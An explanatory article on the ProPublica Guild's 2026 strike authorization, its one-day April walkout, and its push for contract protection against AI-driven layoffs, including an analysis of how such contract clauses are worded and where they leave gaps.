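# The ProPublica Guild's 2026 strike vote and its demand for protection from AI layoffs

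## Who are the two sides, and how does a first union contract come about?

The ProPublica Guild is the labor union of about 150 journalists and business-side staff at ProPublica, a US nonprofit investigative newsroom. In March 2026 its members voted to let their leaders call a strike. One of their demands was a contract clause forbidding layoffs caused by artificial intelligence (AI). They stopped work for 24 hours on April 8, and on July 31 they ratified their first contract, which lasts four years. The union's summary in The NewsGuild's *ProPublica Guild wins first contract on third anniversary of its union recognition* lists an AI policy, an AI committee and priority in rehiring for anyone laid off, but no ban on AI layoffs.

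### ProPublica

ProPublica started in 2008, when newspapers were shrinking and fewer could pay for investigations that take months or years. Its articles are free to read. It often reports with local outlets, and it had 74 partners in 2025. It has won eight Pulitzer Prizes. ProPublica's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists an editorial staff of more than 180, working from New York and from offices in Washington, Texas and four other U.S. regions.

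Donors supply nearly all of ProPublica's money. Of the $70.5 million it took in during 2025, only $1.2 million was earned income and interest. Foundations gave $21.7 million, individuals who each gave $10,000 or more contributed $19.5 million, smaller donors gave $16.5 million, and board members and related grants provided $8.3 million. ProPublica spent $51.3 million, about 78% of it on salaries and benefits. At the end of the year it held $70.9 million in reserve in case of a long downturn or a drop in donations, enough to cover more than 16 months of spending at that rate. These figures are preliminary and unaudited. Not all of the surplus was available for raises, because the income includes gifts toward a five-year expansion plan that began in 2024. Even so, ProPublica was hiring and starting new lines of work while it bargained with its staff, and nothing in its accounts pointed to cuts.

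Stephen Engelberg and Robin Sparkman lead ProPublica together. Engelberg, editor in chief since 2013, runs the newsroom. Sparkman, president since 2021, runs everything else, including budgets, fundraising and human resources, according to ProPublica's staff page. Both held these posts when the staff formed a union.

ProPublica says it has never had layoffs. A spokesperson repeated this around the time of the strike, according to *Workers at nation's largest investigative newsroom, ProPublica, go on strike*, published by the journalism news site The Objective. The union does not dispute it. Mark Olalde, an environment reporter on the Guild's bargaining committee, acknowledged the record to Poynter (2026), a journalism institute, but said he expected layoffs anyway because of the state of the industry. There was plenty of evidence that the industry was in trouble. On February 4, 2026, a few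 weeks before the strike vote, The Washington Post laid off more than 300 journalists. ProPublica's fundraisers mentioned those cuts the next day in *Who Owns ProPublica?* (Shepherd, 2026), where they wrote to donors that nobody owns ProPublica.

### The ProPublica Guild

The staff announced their union on June 21, 2023, and asked Sparkman and Engelberg to recognize it. They had the support of 90% of the people it would cover, according to The NewsGuild's *ProPublica workers form a union and join the Guild*. Their stated reasons had little to do with grievances. One reporter said she was a very happy employee. Paul Kiel, a reporter who had joined before the site launched, called a union a natural step for a staff that had grown from a few dozen people to more than 180. In their mission statement, the staff wrote of keeping the workplace fair and secure whatever happened in the rest of the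 industry. Kiel also told The Spokesman-Review that he knew of few larger newsrooms without a union, so the question had become "why not?" The Objective noted that generative AI was not a major part of the launch statement. It became a central issue only during bargaining.

The Guild is a "wall-to-wall" union, meaning it covers the business and operations departments as well as the newsroom. Its members include reporters, video journalists, copy editors, designers, software developers, communications staff, reporting fellows and fundraisers. They form a bargaining unit, the group of employees whom a union represents and a contract covers. Federal labor law does not extend its protections to supervisors, so the managers who run the departments are on the employer's side in bargaining. The unit's breadth affected the Guild's demands. Business-side staff tend to earn less than the journalists,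 and Poynter reported that raising their pay was one of the union's aims. Any clause on AI and jobs would also have to work for fundraisers and developers as well as reporters.

The unit had more than 130 members in 2023 and more than 150 by the time of the contract. It belongs to the NewsGuild of New York, a local union of nearly 6,000 people that also represents staff at The New York Times, The New Yorker and Reuters. The local is part of the NewsGuild-CWA, the largest US union of journalists and a branch of the Communications Workers of America.

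ProPublica probably recognized the union on a Thursday in early August 2023, though union sources differ by a matter of days. According to the NewsGuild's account of the 2026 contract, members ratified it three years to the day after recognition, which implies Monday, July 31, 2023. The NewsGuild's *ProPublica Guild wins voluntary recognition*, written at the time, dates the news to a Thursday and puts support by then at 97% of eligible staff. *Unionized Staff at ProPublica Walk Off the Job*, from the New York City Central Labor Council, a federation of the city's unions, places recognition in August. A labor news site in western New York reprinted the original announcement on August 13 as *The ProPublica Guild 'Wins Voluntary' Union Recognition* (2023). Bargaining began in December 2023.

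### From recognition to ratification

A first contract in the United States comes about in four stages: recognition, bargaining, a tentative agreement and ratification.

Employees can get a union recognized in two ways. They can petition the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that enforces private-sector labor law, to hold an election. At least 30% of them must support the petition, and the union wins with a majority of the votes cast. Or they can show their employer that a majority wants the union, usually with signed cards, and persuade it to recognize the union without an election. ProPublica recognized its union voluntarily in this way. According to the NLRB's *Conduct Elections*, an employer that recognizes a union voluntarily cannot withdraw recognition for a "reasonable period" of at least six months and at most a year after the first bargaining session.

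For ProPublica that period ended in December 2024 at the latest. Barnes & Thornburg, a law firm for employers, writes in *How long does it take to bargain a union contract* that when talks run on for more than a year, employees who see no benefit from their union often petition to remove it. The Guild still had its members' support more than two years into the talks, when 99% of them took part in the strike vote and 92% voted yes, according to the NewsGuild's *Unionized staff at ProPublica vote to strike* (2026).

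Once a union is recognized, both sides must meet at reasonable times and bargain in good faith over wages, hours and other working conditions. Good faith means making an honest effort to find common ground, but neither side has to make concessions or reach an agreement, according to the NLRB's *Employer/Union Rights and Obligations*. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Labor Relations Act (NLRA)* (2013) confirms that the law does not require a first contract. If honest efforts fail, the employer may declare an impasse, the point at which further talks are useless, and put its last offer into effect. The union can contest that before the NLRB. A union's main way to put pressure on an employer is to strike.

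When the negotiators agree, they have a tentative agreement, which takes effect only after the members vote to ratify it. Staff at the news site Insider went through this process shortly before ProPublica's staff began it. They announced a union in April 2021, and the NLRB certified it that June after a vote of 241 to 14. In June 2023 they went on strike for 13 days, and the strike ended with a tentative agreement, according to The NewsGuild of New York.

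### How long first contracts take

The usual figure for the average time to a first contract comes from the research service Bloomberg Law, whose *What the 'First Contract' Metric Reveals—and Conceals* put it at 463 days in June 2026. ProPublica's three years come to 1,096 days if the count starts on July 31, 2023, or about 2.4 times the average.

Bloomberg Law measures the time to a first contract from the date the NLRB certifies an election, as it explained in *How Long Does It Take Unions to Reach First Contracts?*. ProPublica had no election, so the comparison uses the date of recognition, which is only the nearest equivalent. A few very long negotiations also raise the average. Glenn Spencer of the US Chamber of Commerce, the main business lobby, prefers the median, which he gives as about 374 days, and ProPublica looks even slower by that measure. But an average of ratified contracts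 leaves out every union that has yet to get one. In California, half of the units that voted for a union in 2024 had no contract a year later, according to the UCLA Institute for Research on Labor and Employment's *The Faster Labor Contracts Act, Explained* (2026).

The time it takes to reach a first contract varies widely between newsrooms. Journalists at the Centre Daily Times in Pennsylvania ratified one less than four months after forming their union (Labor Heritage Foundation, *Centre Daily Times Journalists Of Central Pennsylvania Win First Contract*, 2026). At Forbes it took four years (The NewsGuild, *Forbes Union wins first contract four years after unionizing*, 2026).

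Employers' advocates say first contracts take so long because the two sides have never bargained with each other and must write every clause from scratch. The UCLA institute's Kristoffer Smemo says many employers drag out talks on purpose to wear the union down. Olalde blamed the "intransigence" of ProPublica's senior management. But ProPublica recognized the union within two months of its going public, without demanding an election, which is not typical of an employer trying to avoid a union altogether. It seems to have resisted particular clauses instead.

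In June 2026 the House passed a bill to speed up first contracts, the Faster Labor Contracts Act, by 230 votes to 193, according to NPR's *House approves labor-friendly bill with support from 20 Republicans* (2026). The bill would make employers start talks within ten days of recognition and send the two sides to mediation if they had no deal after 90 days. If mediation failed, a panel of three arbitrators would write a binding contract. Under such a law, arbitrators would probably have decided ProPublica's contract in 2024, before AI became such a large part of the dispute. Smemo wrote in September that the bill was unlikely to pass the Senate.

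### The job-security terms

Much of the bargaining at ProPublica concerned a few standard protections covering dismissal for something the employee did and layoffs, in which the employer cuts the position.

In nearly every US state, an employer can dismiss someone for any reason the law does not forbid. A just-cause clause requires the employer to have a sufficient, provable reason to dismiss or discipline someone. For example, an editor who wanted to fire a reporter over a disputed correction would have to show that the reporter was at fault and that the fault was serious enough to justify firing.

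Seniority protection gives weight to length of service when an employer chooses whom to lay off. According to The NewsGuild, the Texas Tribune, a nonprofit newsroom that works closely with ProPublica, cut 10% of its staff in 2023 in its first layoffs ever, including some of its longest-serving employees. A seniority clause would have counted in their favor. The remaining staff later formed a union.

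A recall list gives laid-off staff priority for job openings for a set time. Under ProPublica's 2026 contract, a laid-off copy editor would stay on the list for 14 months. Severance is a payment to laid-off staff, often in proportion to their years of service. At two weeks' pay per year, a photo editor with ten years of service would receive 20 weeks' pay. Some contracts provide enhanced severance, a larger payment than usual, when AI causes the layoff. The employer can still cut the job, but these terms make the cut more expensive or easier to recover from.

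All of these clauses depend on grievance and arbitration, the procedure for enforcing a contract. A union that believes the employer has broken a clause files a grievance, a formal complaint to management. If the two sides cannot settle it, a neutral arbitrator hears the case and makes a binding ruling. (The arbitrators in the House bill would instead write the contract itself.) Journalists at Politico won a grievance case in December 2025. The arbitrator found that the company had broken its contract by launching two AI products without notifying and consulting the union, Poynter reported.

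### Why a contract binds and a policy usually does not

A company policy states what management intends to do, and management can generally rewrite it. In a workplace without a union, the employer has no duty to bargain before making a change, a principle the NLRB restated in *Board revises standard on employers duty to bargain before changing terms*. Employees who think the company has ignored its own policy can complain, but they usually have no arbitrator to hear the complaint.

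A union changes this in part, even before there is a contract, because the employer must bargain before it alters wages or working conditions. It may still impose its own terms after a genuine impasse. The two sides disputed whether this duty covered the AI policy that ProPublica adopted in March 2026.

According to NLRB's *Bargaining in good faith with employees' union representative*, an employer must sign the contract it has agreed to and cannot change any term without the union's consent. If the employer breaks a term, the union can take the case to arbitration. The terms stay in effect after the contract expires, while the two sides bargain over the next one. Kiel said in 2023 that managers had talked with reporters about their concerns, but that a contract could set out clear expectations.

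A union contract protects staff only in the ways its wording specifies. Politico's union won its case because its contract required notice and consultation on AI. Such a clause gives staff a say before a new tool arrives, but an arbitrator could not use it to forbid a layoff that the tool made possible unless the contract also restricted layoffs.

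## What did the staff vote for in March 2026, and what followed?

The March 2026 vote authorized the Guild's bargaining committee to call a strike over the whole contract dispute, in which a ban on AI layoffs was one of several demands. The committee called one strike, on April 8, almost three weeks after the vote.

### From the pledge to the vote

*More Than 80% Of ProPublica Guild Members Sign Strike Pledge* (2026) reported that by February 10, more than 80% of members, at least 120 people in a unit of 150, had signed a pledge to walk out if management did not agree to a fair contract. A pledge does not authorize a strike, but it gives union leaders and management an idea of how many people would stop work.

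Strikers generally lose their pay, so the members raised money, separate from the NewsGuild's finances, for colleagues who could not afford to miss a day. Around the time of the vote, ProPublica Guild's *Support ProPublica Workers in Our Fight for a Fair Contract* showed $31,692 from 464 donors. The lowest salary in the contract that members later ratified is $75,000 a year, or roughly $290 a day, so the fund could have replaced one day's pay for about 110 people at that salary. That was plenty for a one-day strike in which only some members needed help, but it would not have lasted long in an open-ended strike.

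On February 11, members held a practice picket in Washington, D.C. Jon Schleuss, president of the NewsGuild-CWA, joined them, according to CWA's *ProPublica NewsGuild Members Are Ready To Strike*. Members also held practice pickets in New York, Chicago and Austin before the vote.

The vote closed on the evening of Thursday, March 19, and The NewsGuild announced that 92% had voted to authorize a strike, with 99% turnout. Management did not immediately respond to a reporter's request for comment, according to TheWrap's *ProPublica's Unionized Staff Vote to Authorize Strike*.

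### What the figures mean

The 92% is a share of the votes cast. If 99% of 150 people voted, they cast 148 or 149 ballots, about 137 in favor and roughly a dozen against. One or two people did not vote, so about 91% of the whole unit voted in favor.

The size of the unit is less certain than the percentages. Most accounts put it at about 150 members, but Schleuss gave the number as 140 in a statement on the day of the strike, printed in *ProPublica Union Launches 24-Hour ULP Walkout After AI Talks 'Stymie' Contract Talks* (2026). With 140 members, the same share would mean about 128 yes votes.

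Some supporters misreported the result. CWA's *Get Involved!* reported that 99% of voting members voted yes, which mistakes the turnout for the share in favor and would mean only one or two people voted no.

Management could tell from such a lopsided vote that a strike would probably stop most of the unit's work. The 92% who voted yes backed a strike for a contract, and the union wanted that contract to ban AI layoffs, but the vote did not measure support for any single demand. A fundraiser who cared mainly about pay and a reporter who cared mainly about AI would both have voted yes. Katie Campbell, a Guild member, said that colleagues held varying opinions about AI at work and that some welcomed it for tedious tasks, according to Sato in *Unionized ProPublica staff are on strike over AI, layoffs, and wages*.

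The authorization was also limited to five days of strike action, four of which remained at the end of April, according to *Fighting the Machine* (2026), an article in the Columbia Journalism Review. The committee could spread those days out or threaten to use them, but it did not have a mandate for an indefinite strike.

### What the union wanted

The Guild's four main demands were just cause for discipline and dismissal, seniority protection in layoffs, higher pay, and limits on AI. The STAND, a labor news site in Washington State, gave the most detailed account of the Guild's case in *ProPublica Guild ready to strike* (2026).

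The Guild called the existing disciplinary system arbitrary. It accused managers of using "performance improvement plans", which set targets for an employee whose work they consider poor, as a pretext for firing people. It wanted a just-cause clause, a transparent disciplinary process and the right to have a union representative present on request. In February, the Guild said management had rejected just cause. In April, however, a ProPublica spokesperson told Poynter (2026) that the company's proposals on just cause and other issues mirrored those in contracts at The Atlantic and The New Yorker. Management had evidently offered some form of just cause by then, and the two sides disagreed over whether it was strong enough. The union usually complained that management refused "standard" protections, which is consistent with management having offered weaker ones.

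The Guild wanted seniority to count in layoffs partly to protect the just-cause clause. It argued that without such a rule, a manager could use a layoff to remove someone who could not be fired for cause. The Guild also wanted management to commit in writing to drawing on ProPublica's reserves before cutting jobs if fundraising fell. It said management had often promised this to staff, recruits and donors. The reserves were large enough to protect jobs for a long time.

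Neither of these terms would have banned layoffs caused by AI. A seniority rule affects who loses a job, but the employer still decides how many jobs to cut. The promise about reserves applied to a fall in donations, so it would not have helped two copy editors if ProPublica had plenty of money but decided that software could do their work.

The union wanted raises that kept up with the cost of living. It considered the annual raises management had offered too small, according to NYC CLC's *Take Action*, an appeal from the city's labor council. The union also wanted to narrow pay gaps within the staff. Local reporters tended to earn less than national ones, and business-side employees often had to live in New York City despite their lower pay. Management replied that its salaries and benefits already exceeded those of many other news organizations. Pay seems to have caused less bitterness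 than the other issues. Mark Olalde, the reporter on the bargaining committee, had earlier helped unionize a newspaper owned by Gannett, the for-profit chain now called USA Today Co. He told Poynter that ProPublica was not fighting the union on wages and benefits the way Gannett had.

On AI, the union wanted a ban on layoffs caused by the technology, disclosure to readers when AI helped produce a story, and a say in how the newsroom used it.

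AI moved up the union's list of issues as the dispute went on. It came last in the February announcement of the pledge and in the petition the Guild was then circulating. In the announcement of the vote it came second, after job security. By the day of the strike it was first, both in the list of grievances and in the headline of NewsGuild of New York's *ON STRIKE* (2026). The other demands remained, but the Guild had a new grievance because ProPublica had adopted an AI policy in March that the union said it had no chance to negotiate. AI also probably drew more outside attention than seniority rules or cost-of-living raises would have, since newsrooms across the country were arguing about it.

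### The strike of April 8

On Monday, April 6, the Guild filed an unfair labor practice charge with the NLRB over the AI policy. On Tuesday Schleuss urged management in a letter to accept contract language on AI. He praised two ProPublica investigations in which reporters had used AI, one into nonprofits that had removed diversity language from their statements and one into cuts at federal health agencies. Tucker (2026) quoted the letter in *Support ProPublica Guild, ready to strike for AI safeguards* to show that the union did not oppose AI itself. On Wednesday the staff walked out.

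Schleuss called the walkout an unfair labor practice strike. A US employer may not permanently replace workers who strike over such a practice. Schleuss said the strike was over management's refusal to agree to a fair contract, but an employer may lawfully refuse to agree if it bargains in good faith. The charge about the AI policy was a stronger basis for calling it an unfair labor practice strike.

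Members picketed in New York, Chicago and Washington. The New York picket ran from nine to five outside ProPublica's headquarters, with a lunchtime rally and Scabby the Rat, the giant inflatable rat that American unions set up outside employers during disputes. Marchers chanted "you can't replace us with AI!", according to Hell Gate's *ProPublica's One-Day Strike Against AI*. About two dozen people picketed in New York, according to a report by Nieman Lab, a site that covers the news business, excerpted in Slashdot's *First US Newsroom Strike For AI Protections Staged by ProPublica's Journalists*. About a dozen picketed in Washington, according to Scott's *ProPublica journalists go on strike partly over use of AI*. The Chicago picketers included Jeremy Kohler, a reporter who had traveled from St. Louis.

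These numbers are small for a unit of 150, but they are a poor measure of how many people stopped work, since ProPublica's staff are scattered across the country. Nieman Lab and Hell Gate both put the number of strikers at about 150, which is the size of the whole unit and may not be a count of who stayed off the job. The strike affected at least one public event. Olalde told Poynter that union members would miss an online panel that day on how to use ProPublica's database of financial disclosures by political appointees.

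The Guild also asked the public to respect a "digital picket line" for the day by avoiding ProPublica's website, newsletters and social media accounts, as well as its stories on other outlets' sites. Sarah Tucker, who edits The STAND, had promised beforehand to leave ProPublica's articles out of the site's daily email to thousands of readers.

A one-day boycott could do little direct financial harm to ProPublica, which depends on donations rather than clicks. Losing one Wednesday has little effect on investigations that take months, and an employer ordinarily saves a day's wages when its staff strike for a day. The pressure was on ProPublica's reputation, especially with the readers and foundations that fund its work. Pictures of its own reporters on a picket line could embarrass an organization that raises money to expose abuses of power. Susan DeCarava, president of the NewsGuild of New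 York, told The Objective that the purpose was to send management "a strong statement".

The union also tried to show how many outsiders supported it. Nieman Lab reported that a petition launched on the day of the strike had about 4,200 signatures by the next morning. The Guild had been collecting signatures on a petition since at least February, and supporters could also send management a ready-made email.

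A ProPublica spokesperson said the organization was "committed to reaching a fair and sustainable first contract" and that its proposals resembled those at The Atlantic, The New Yorker and The New York Times, according to TheWrap's *ProPublica Union Launches 24-Hour Walkout After AI Talks Stymie Contract Negotiations*. The spokesperson also said it was too soon to know how AI would affect the work and that ProPublica would not make promises it could not responsibly keep. Alexis Stephens, the communications director, told The Washington Post that the union's complaints about the AI policy were "unfounded".

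### From the strike to the contract

The strike did not produce an immediate deal. When the Guild walked out, it announced no further strike dates but did not rule them out. On April 30, the Columbia Journalism Review reported that the two sides still disagreed on AI. Tyson Evans, ProPublica's chief product and brand officer, told the magazine that management did not see the contract as a useful place for explicit guarantees about AI.

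Members ratified a contract that summer. The NewsGuild called the vote overwhelming but did not give a count. Its history of the campaign mentions the petition, letters from supporters, recorded testimonials from members and a single 24-hour strike, the first work stoppage in ProPublica's history. CWA also referred to a one-day strike in April. The committee apparently never used the other four days.

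It is hard to tell how much the strike helped. The two sides had bargained for 28 months before it and finished about four months after it, which fits the union's view that pressure worked. The prospect of four more strike days may have mattered as much as the one-day strike itself. But the talks may also have sped up because the union stopped insisting on a ban on AI layoffs, as its summary of the contract doesn't list one.

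### Was it the first US newsroom strike over AI?

Many reports called the ProPublica strike a first, but they did not all mean the same thing. *The Journalists Striking Over AI* (Muldowney, 2026), a newsletter article, made the boldest claim, calling ProPublica's staff the first journalists to strike over AI provisions, without naming a country. That is doubtful because, according to the Reuters Institute's *Like nailing jell-o to a wall*, Italy's main journalists' union called two strike days at about the same time as the ProPublica dispute, over publishers' refusal to accept basic rules on AI.

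The Objective called this the first US work stoppage in any industry held partly over generative AI. That is wrong, because Hollywood's screenwriters struck in 2023, and limits on AI-written scripts were among their best-known demands. Ulaby (2026) recalled that strike in *Hollywood studios reach a tentative agreement with writers union*, published two days before the ProPublica strike. Nurses in New York had also ended a monthlong strike in February 2026 with a tentative deal that included AI safeguards, according to an Associated Press headline on Fortune's *Strikes* page.

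The claim is stronger if limited to newsrooms. American journalists had struck several times in the preceding years, mostly over other issues. More than 750 Washington Post employees walked out for a day in December 2023 over job cuts and stalled contract talks, according to Michigan Public's *'Washington Post' journalists stage daylong strike under threat of job cuts* (2023). Staff at two Gannett newspapers, in Austin and Rochester, struck on April 8, 2024, two years to the day before ProPublica's staff did. Poynter attributed the Gannett strikes to stalled negotiations. Stalled negotiations can involve many issues, and AI may have been among them at some papers, so it is risky to claim that no US newsroom of any size had ever struck partly over AI.

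The Times Tech Guild is a different case. It represents technology staff at The New York Times, such as software engineers, and it struck in the week of the November 2024 presidential election. Its chair called that an unfair labor practice strike too, according to Fortune (2024). The union reached a tentative first contract about a month later, and Peters (2024), in *NYT tech workers win tentative union contract after election week strike*, singled out its guaranteed raises. Since the strikers were not the paper's reporters and editors, the walkout was not a newsroom strike in the usual sense. (The distinction is less tidy at ProPublica, where developers and fundraisers belong to the same unit as the journalists.)

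Two other disputes came close to a strike. Union staff at Ziff Davis, a digital publisher whose titles included PCMag and Mashable, voted in July 2024 to authorize a walkout, and their contract includes AI terms. The union at New York magazine threatened to strike in early 2025. Nieman Lab's *The Weekly Wrap* (2026) carried the headline that ProPublica's union had authorized "the first U.S. newsroom strike over AI protections". This could mean that ProPublica's strike was the first or that its vote was. Events in April bore out the claim about the strike, with the possible exception of the small papers. The Ziff Davis vote weakens the claim about the vote, but how much depends on how large a part AI played there and on whether a group of websites counts as a major newsroom.

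After the strike, Nieman Lab more carefully described ProPublica as the first major US newsroom to strike partly to demand protection from AI-related layoffs. None of the earlier disputes contradicts that. The word "major" is needed to exclude the smaller papers, and "partly" is needed because the staff were also striking over just cause, seniority and pay.

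## What protection from AI did the union ask for, and what did management offer?

The Guild asked for a ban on AI layoffs, disclosure of AI use to readers, human involvement in AI-assisted work, a say over new tools, and a right to refuse tools that staff honestly believed would damage their journalism. Management offered extra severance to anyone laid off because of AI and promised not to make digital replicas of employees' work. Neither side appears to have published its proposals, so the public record is limited to interviews and union statements, which describe the demands in general terms. Whether a ban would save a particular job depends on its exact wording.

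### The Guild's demands

Nieman Lab described the ban most precisely, writing that the union wanted contract language that would "prohibit layoffs resulting from AI adoption", according to the excerpt on Slashdot. Scott, who interviewed Mark Olalde of the Guild's bargaining committee for The Washington Post, described a broader request, that ProPublica commit to not replacing jobs with AI. Only the broader commitment would prevent ProPublica from using software to replace a copy editor who resigned. Most accounts mention only layoffs, so the Guild's proposal was probably the narrower one.

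The Guild had developed its position partly with other unions. In 2025 it and 16 other unions at nonprofit newsrooms sought shared protections from generative AI, software that produces content such as text and images. The Objective reported that they wanted no layoffs over its introduction and a right to keep bargaining about how newsrooms used it. They also wanted employers to disclose AI use, not monitor how staff used AI tools, and get the union's consent and pay compensation before licensing published work to train AI. The Guild cited this joint effort the day before the strike. But monitoring and training deals do not appear in accounts of the 2026 ProPublica talks, so those points may have been less important there or already settled.

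The two sides largely agreed on disclosure and human involvement. In its AI policy, published in March, ProPublica had already promised to have journalists review any work done with AI's help and to tell readers about it. Olalde told Scott that the union agreed with those principles but wanted them in the contract, where management could not change them alone. He told Sato that staff and management also generally agreed that ProPublica was not using AI to write stories or to create photos and videos "at this point". He wanted an AI article in the contract to make some of these understandings binding.

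Such rules are hard to word. Journalists use AI at every stage from early reporting to publication, and Alex Mahadevan, who studies AI in journalism at Poynter, thought a blanket duty to disclose it could do readers a disservice (Bauder, 2026, *More complex by the day*). For example, readers would learn very little from a label on every story whose reporter had used transcription software. It is also unclear how a rule that a human must edit AI output would apply to a chatbot that answers readers' questions. Disclosure may also hurt the publisher. According to Benjamin Toff of the University of Minnesota, most Americans consider disclosure very important, but it makes them trust the stories less.

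The Guild also wanted a say in how, why and when ProPublica introduced AI. It seems to have wanted more than advance notice but less than a veto. The Guild offered to bargain over AI issues as they arose, but management refused, according to Olalde's account in Muldowney. Under such an arrangement, managers who wanted a new headline-writing tool would have had to negotiate first, but would not necessarily have needed the union's agreement. The union at EdSource, a California education news site, went further in April 2026 and demanded that generative AI tools need its approval, according to the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR).

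Olalde was most specific about the right to refuse an AI tool. He told Poynter that members should be able to do so without facing discipline if they believed in good faith that the tool would introduce factual errors, slow down their work or break ProPublica's own ethical guidelines. Under that standard, the belief would have to be honest but not necessarily correct. For example, a reporter could refuse a summarizing tool that had invented a quotation the week before without having to prove that it would do so again.

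The second of those grounds is the broadest. Almost any new tool slows people down while they learn it, so managers could reasonably have worried that staff would refuse anything unfamiliar. A just-cause clause would have given staff some protection anyway, since management would have had to justify any discipline to an arbitrator. But refusing a manager's instruction is often enough to justify discipline, and the Guild's proposal would have ruled out that justification in these cases. Management rejected this proposal as well, according to Muldowney.

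Olalde said the union had made "concession after concession" on AI by the day of the strike, so its earlier proposals were presumably stronger than the ones he described.

### Management's offers

When The NewsGuild announced the strike vote, it said management had "rejected any restrictions on replacing jobs with AI". The union repeated this on the day of the strike. This is the union's account, but it is consistent with management's public refusal to put explicit guarantees about AI in the contract. Both offers that management disclosed would have left ProPublica free to replace jobs with AI.

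The more important offer was enhanced severance. Tyson Evans, the chief product and brand officer, told Bauder before the strike vote that ProPublica was proposing expanded packages for anyone affected in the "unlikely event" of AI-related layoffs. This was still management's counterproposal to the ban when the staff walked out in April. Neither Evans nor the union said how many weeks of pay the offer included, which makes it hard to judge. The amount matters because a package as large as a year's pay might discourage layoffs, while four extra weeks would add little.

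Like ProPublica's offer, Politico's contract requires higher severance for AI-related layoffs, according to the Reuters Institute. Some contracts that let AI eliminate jobs also provide for transfers to other roles, with appropriate training, and give the extra severance to those who leave, according to NewsGuild's *Guild members are winning strong protections from employer-pushed AI*. Under such terms, a production editor whose work had been automated might retrain as an audience editor. Public descriptions of ProPublica's offer mention only the extra severance.

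Enhanced severance, like a ban, requires someone to decide whether AI caused a layoff. If management can decide this alone, it can avoid the extra payment by blaming the budget. The severance clause would need to define "AI-related" and let the union challenge management's explanation. It is not clear whether ProPublica's proposal did either.

Evans told CJR about the other offer, a promise that ProPublica would not use AI to create digital replicas of employees' work. A digital replica is usually an imitation of someone's face or voice. Managers at The New York Times proposed a rule like this to their union, covering reporters' images, voices and likenesses. As CJR reported it, Evans's promise covered employees' "work", which might also include imitations of a reporter's writing style. Either version would do little to protect jobs, because ProPublica could replace a copy editor with general-purpose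 software without imitating anyone. Evans mentioned the promise while explaining that management did not want explicit guarantees in the contract, so it may have been an assurance rather than a proposed clause.

### How an AI-layoff ban works

A ban on AI layoffs needs a definition of AI, a definition of the job loss it forbids, and a phrase that connects the two. One example is the contract at Ziff Davis, the digital publisher, whose full text appears in CWA's *Ziff Davis Creators Guild (ZDCG) 2024 Contract Negotiations on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The company may not lay off anyone in the bargaining unit "as a result of the implementation of Generative AI technology" or use generative AI to lower anyone's base salary.

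The Ziff Davis contract defines generative AI as technology "capable of creating content, in whole or in part" by machine learning. It excludes existing aids such as spell-check and grammar checks. A tool that rewrites paragraphs clearly falls under the ban. But a software company might rebuild its grammar checker around a language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. The employer would then say the exclusion still covered the checker, and the union would disagree because the checker now used generative AI.

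ProPublica has explored a tool that would raise a similar problem. In 2025 it joined a Lenfest Institute program to look into using AI to sort news tips and route them to the right people, according to The Objective. The Ziff Davis definition might cover such a system if it ran on a language model, because it would be capable of creating content even if it never wrote anything for publication.

The phrase "as a result of" can be read in at least three ways. An employer could argue that AI must be the only cause, so any genuine budget problem would defeat the union's claim. A union could argue that AI need only have contributed. A middle reading is the "but-for" test, under which AI counts as the cause if the layoff would not have happened without it. This is probably the most natural reading, but the contract does not settle the matter.

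Banning layoffs caused "in whole or in part" by AI would make clear that the ban applies even when money is also short. The Ziff Davis contract uses that phrase in its definition of generative AI and in its rule on labeling AI content, but not in its ban on layoffs, so a company lawyer could argue that the negotiators left it out on purpose.

A ban on "replacing" jobs, the word in Scott's account of the Guild's demand, has a different weakness, which is that a strict reading might allow layoffs when AI does only part of each person's work. If a tool did half the work of each of eight editors, the newsroom would need only four, even though the tool had not replaced any one of them. Wording that refers to layoffs caused by AI handles this case better.

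The Ziff Davis ban does not specify who must prove the cause of a layoff. In American labor arbitration, the union usually has to prove that the employer broke the contract, although the employer has to prove just cause when it disciplines someone. The union would therefore normally start an AI-layoff case at a disadvantage, because management has most of the evidence, including budgets, internal messages and the software seller's promises about savings. A union can generally demand information it needs for a grievance, but managers may never have written down why they chose one department over another.

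Negotiators could shift the burden of proof to the employer. For example, a contract could presume that AI caused any layoff within a year of a new AI tool's arrival in the same department, unless the employer proved otherwise. Requiring advance notice of new tools also helps with proof. Ziff Davis must give a joint committee reasonable notice and a chance to discuss before it introduces generative AI tools for editorial work that affect unit members' jobs. If layoffs followed, the union would at least have a record of when the tool arrived and what managers had said it was for.

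If the union won, an arbitrator could typically order the employer to give the laid-off staff their jobs back and pay their lost wages, minus what they had earned elsewhere. The arbitrator's powers come from the contract, and the two sides can agree to narrow or widen them. The arbitrator is less likely to order the employer to stop using the software, since a ban on layoffs does not forbid the software. Politico's management dismantled its AI tools after arbitration, according to Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026), but that case was about how the company had introduced them.

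### What a narrow ban leaves open

An employer barred from making layoffs because of AI can still shrink its staff, most simply by leaving jobs empty when people resign or retire. A desk of eight that loses one person a year and hires no one will be down to four people in four years, the length of ProPublica's contract, without any layoffs. The New Republic, a political magazine, agreed to a wider ban that covers this case. According to NewsGuild, the magazine's contract forbids using AI to lay people off, fill vacant positions or reduce pay.

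Buyouts are payments to employees who agree to leave. They are formally voluntary, so a ban on layoffs would not ordinarily stop them, even if some staff accept because they expect layoffs to follow. In April 2026, the union at The Associated Press said more than 120 staff members had received buyout offers, just as the company announced that it intended to shift toward AI and video, the Reuters Institute reported.

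Reassignment is another gap. A photo editor could keep a job but be moved to checking AI-written captions, which the editor may not want to do. A ban on pay cuts helps, but the Ziff Davis contract protects "base salary", which would not normally include overtime or bonuses. The contract also does not plainly prevent the company from creating a lower-paid role for the next person it hires.

Freelancers and other contractors generally fall outside the bargaining unit, so a newsroom could replace a freelance illustrator with an image generator without breaking a ban on AI layoffs. It could also send its copy-editing to an outside company that relies on AI. If it then laid off its own copy editors, the union would argue that AI had caused the layoffs, and the newsroom would attribute them to outsourcing. Many union contracts restrict outsourcing in a separate clause, which may be more useful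 in that dispute than the AI clause.

Some promises apply only to certain people or tasks. ABC News agreed not to lay off "current employees" because of generative AI, CJR reported. If "current" means employed when the contract took effect, the ban doesn't protect later hires and covers fewer of the staff each year. The Seattle Times agreed not to use AI to interview sources or write stories, but the union objected that this left out copy editors and photographers (Kaste, 2026, *Seattle Times journalists picket over AI*). The same gap would matter at ProPublica, where the union represents many employees who aren't reporters.

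### An invented example

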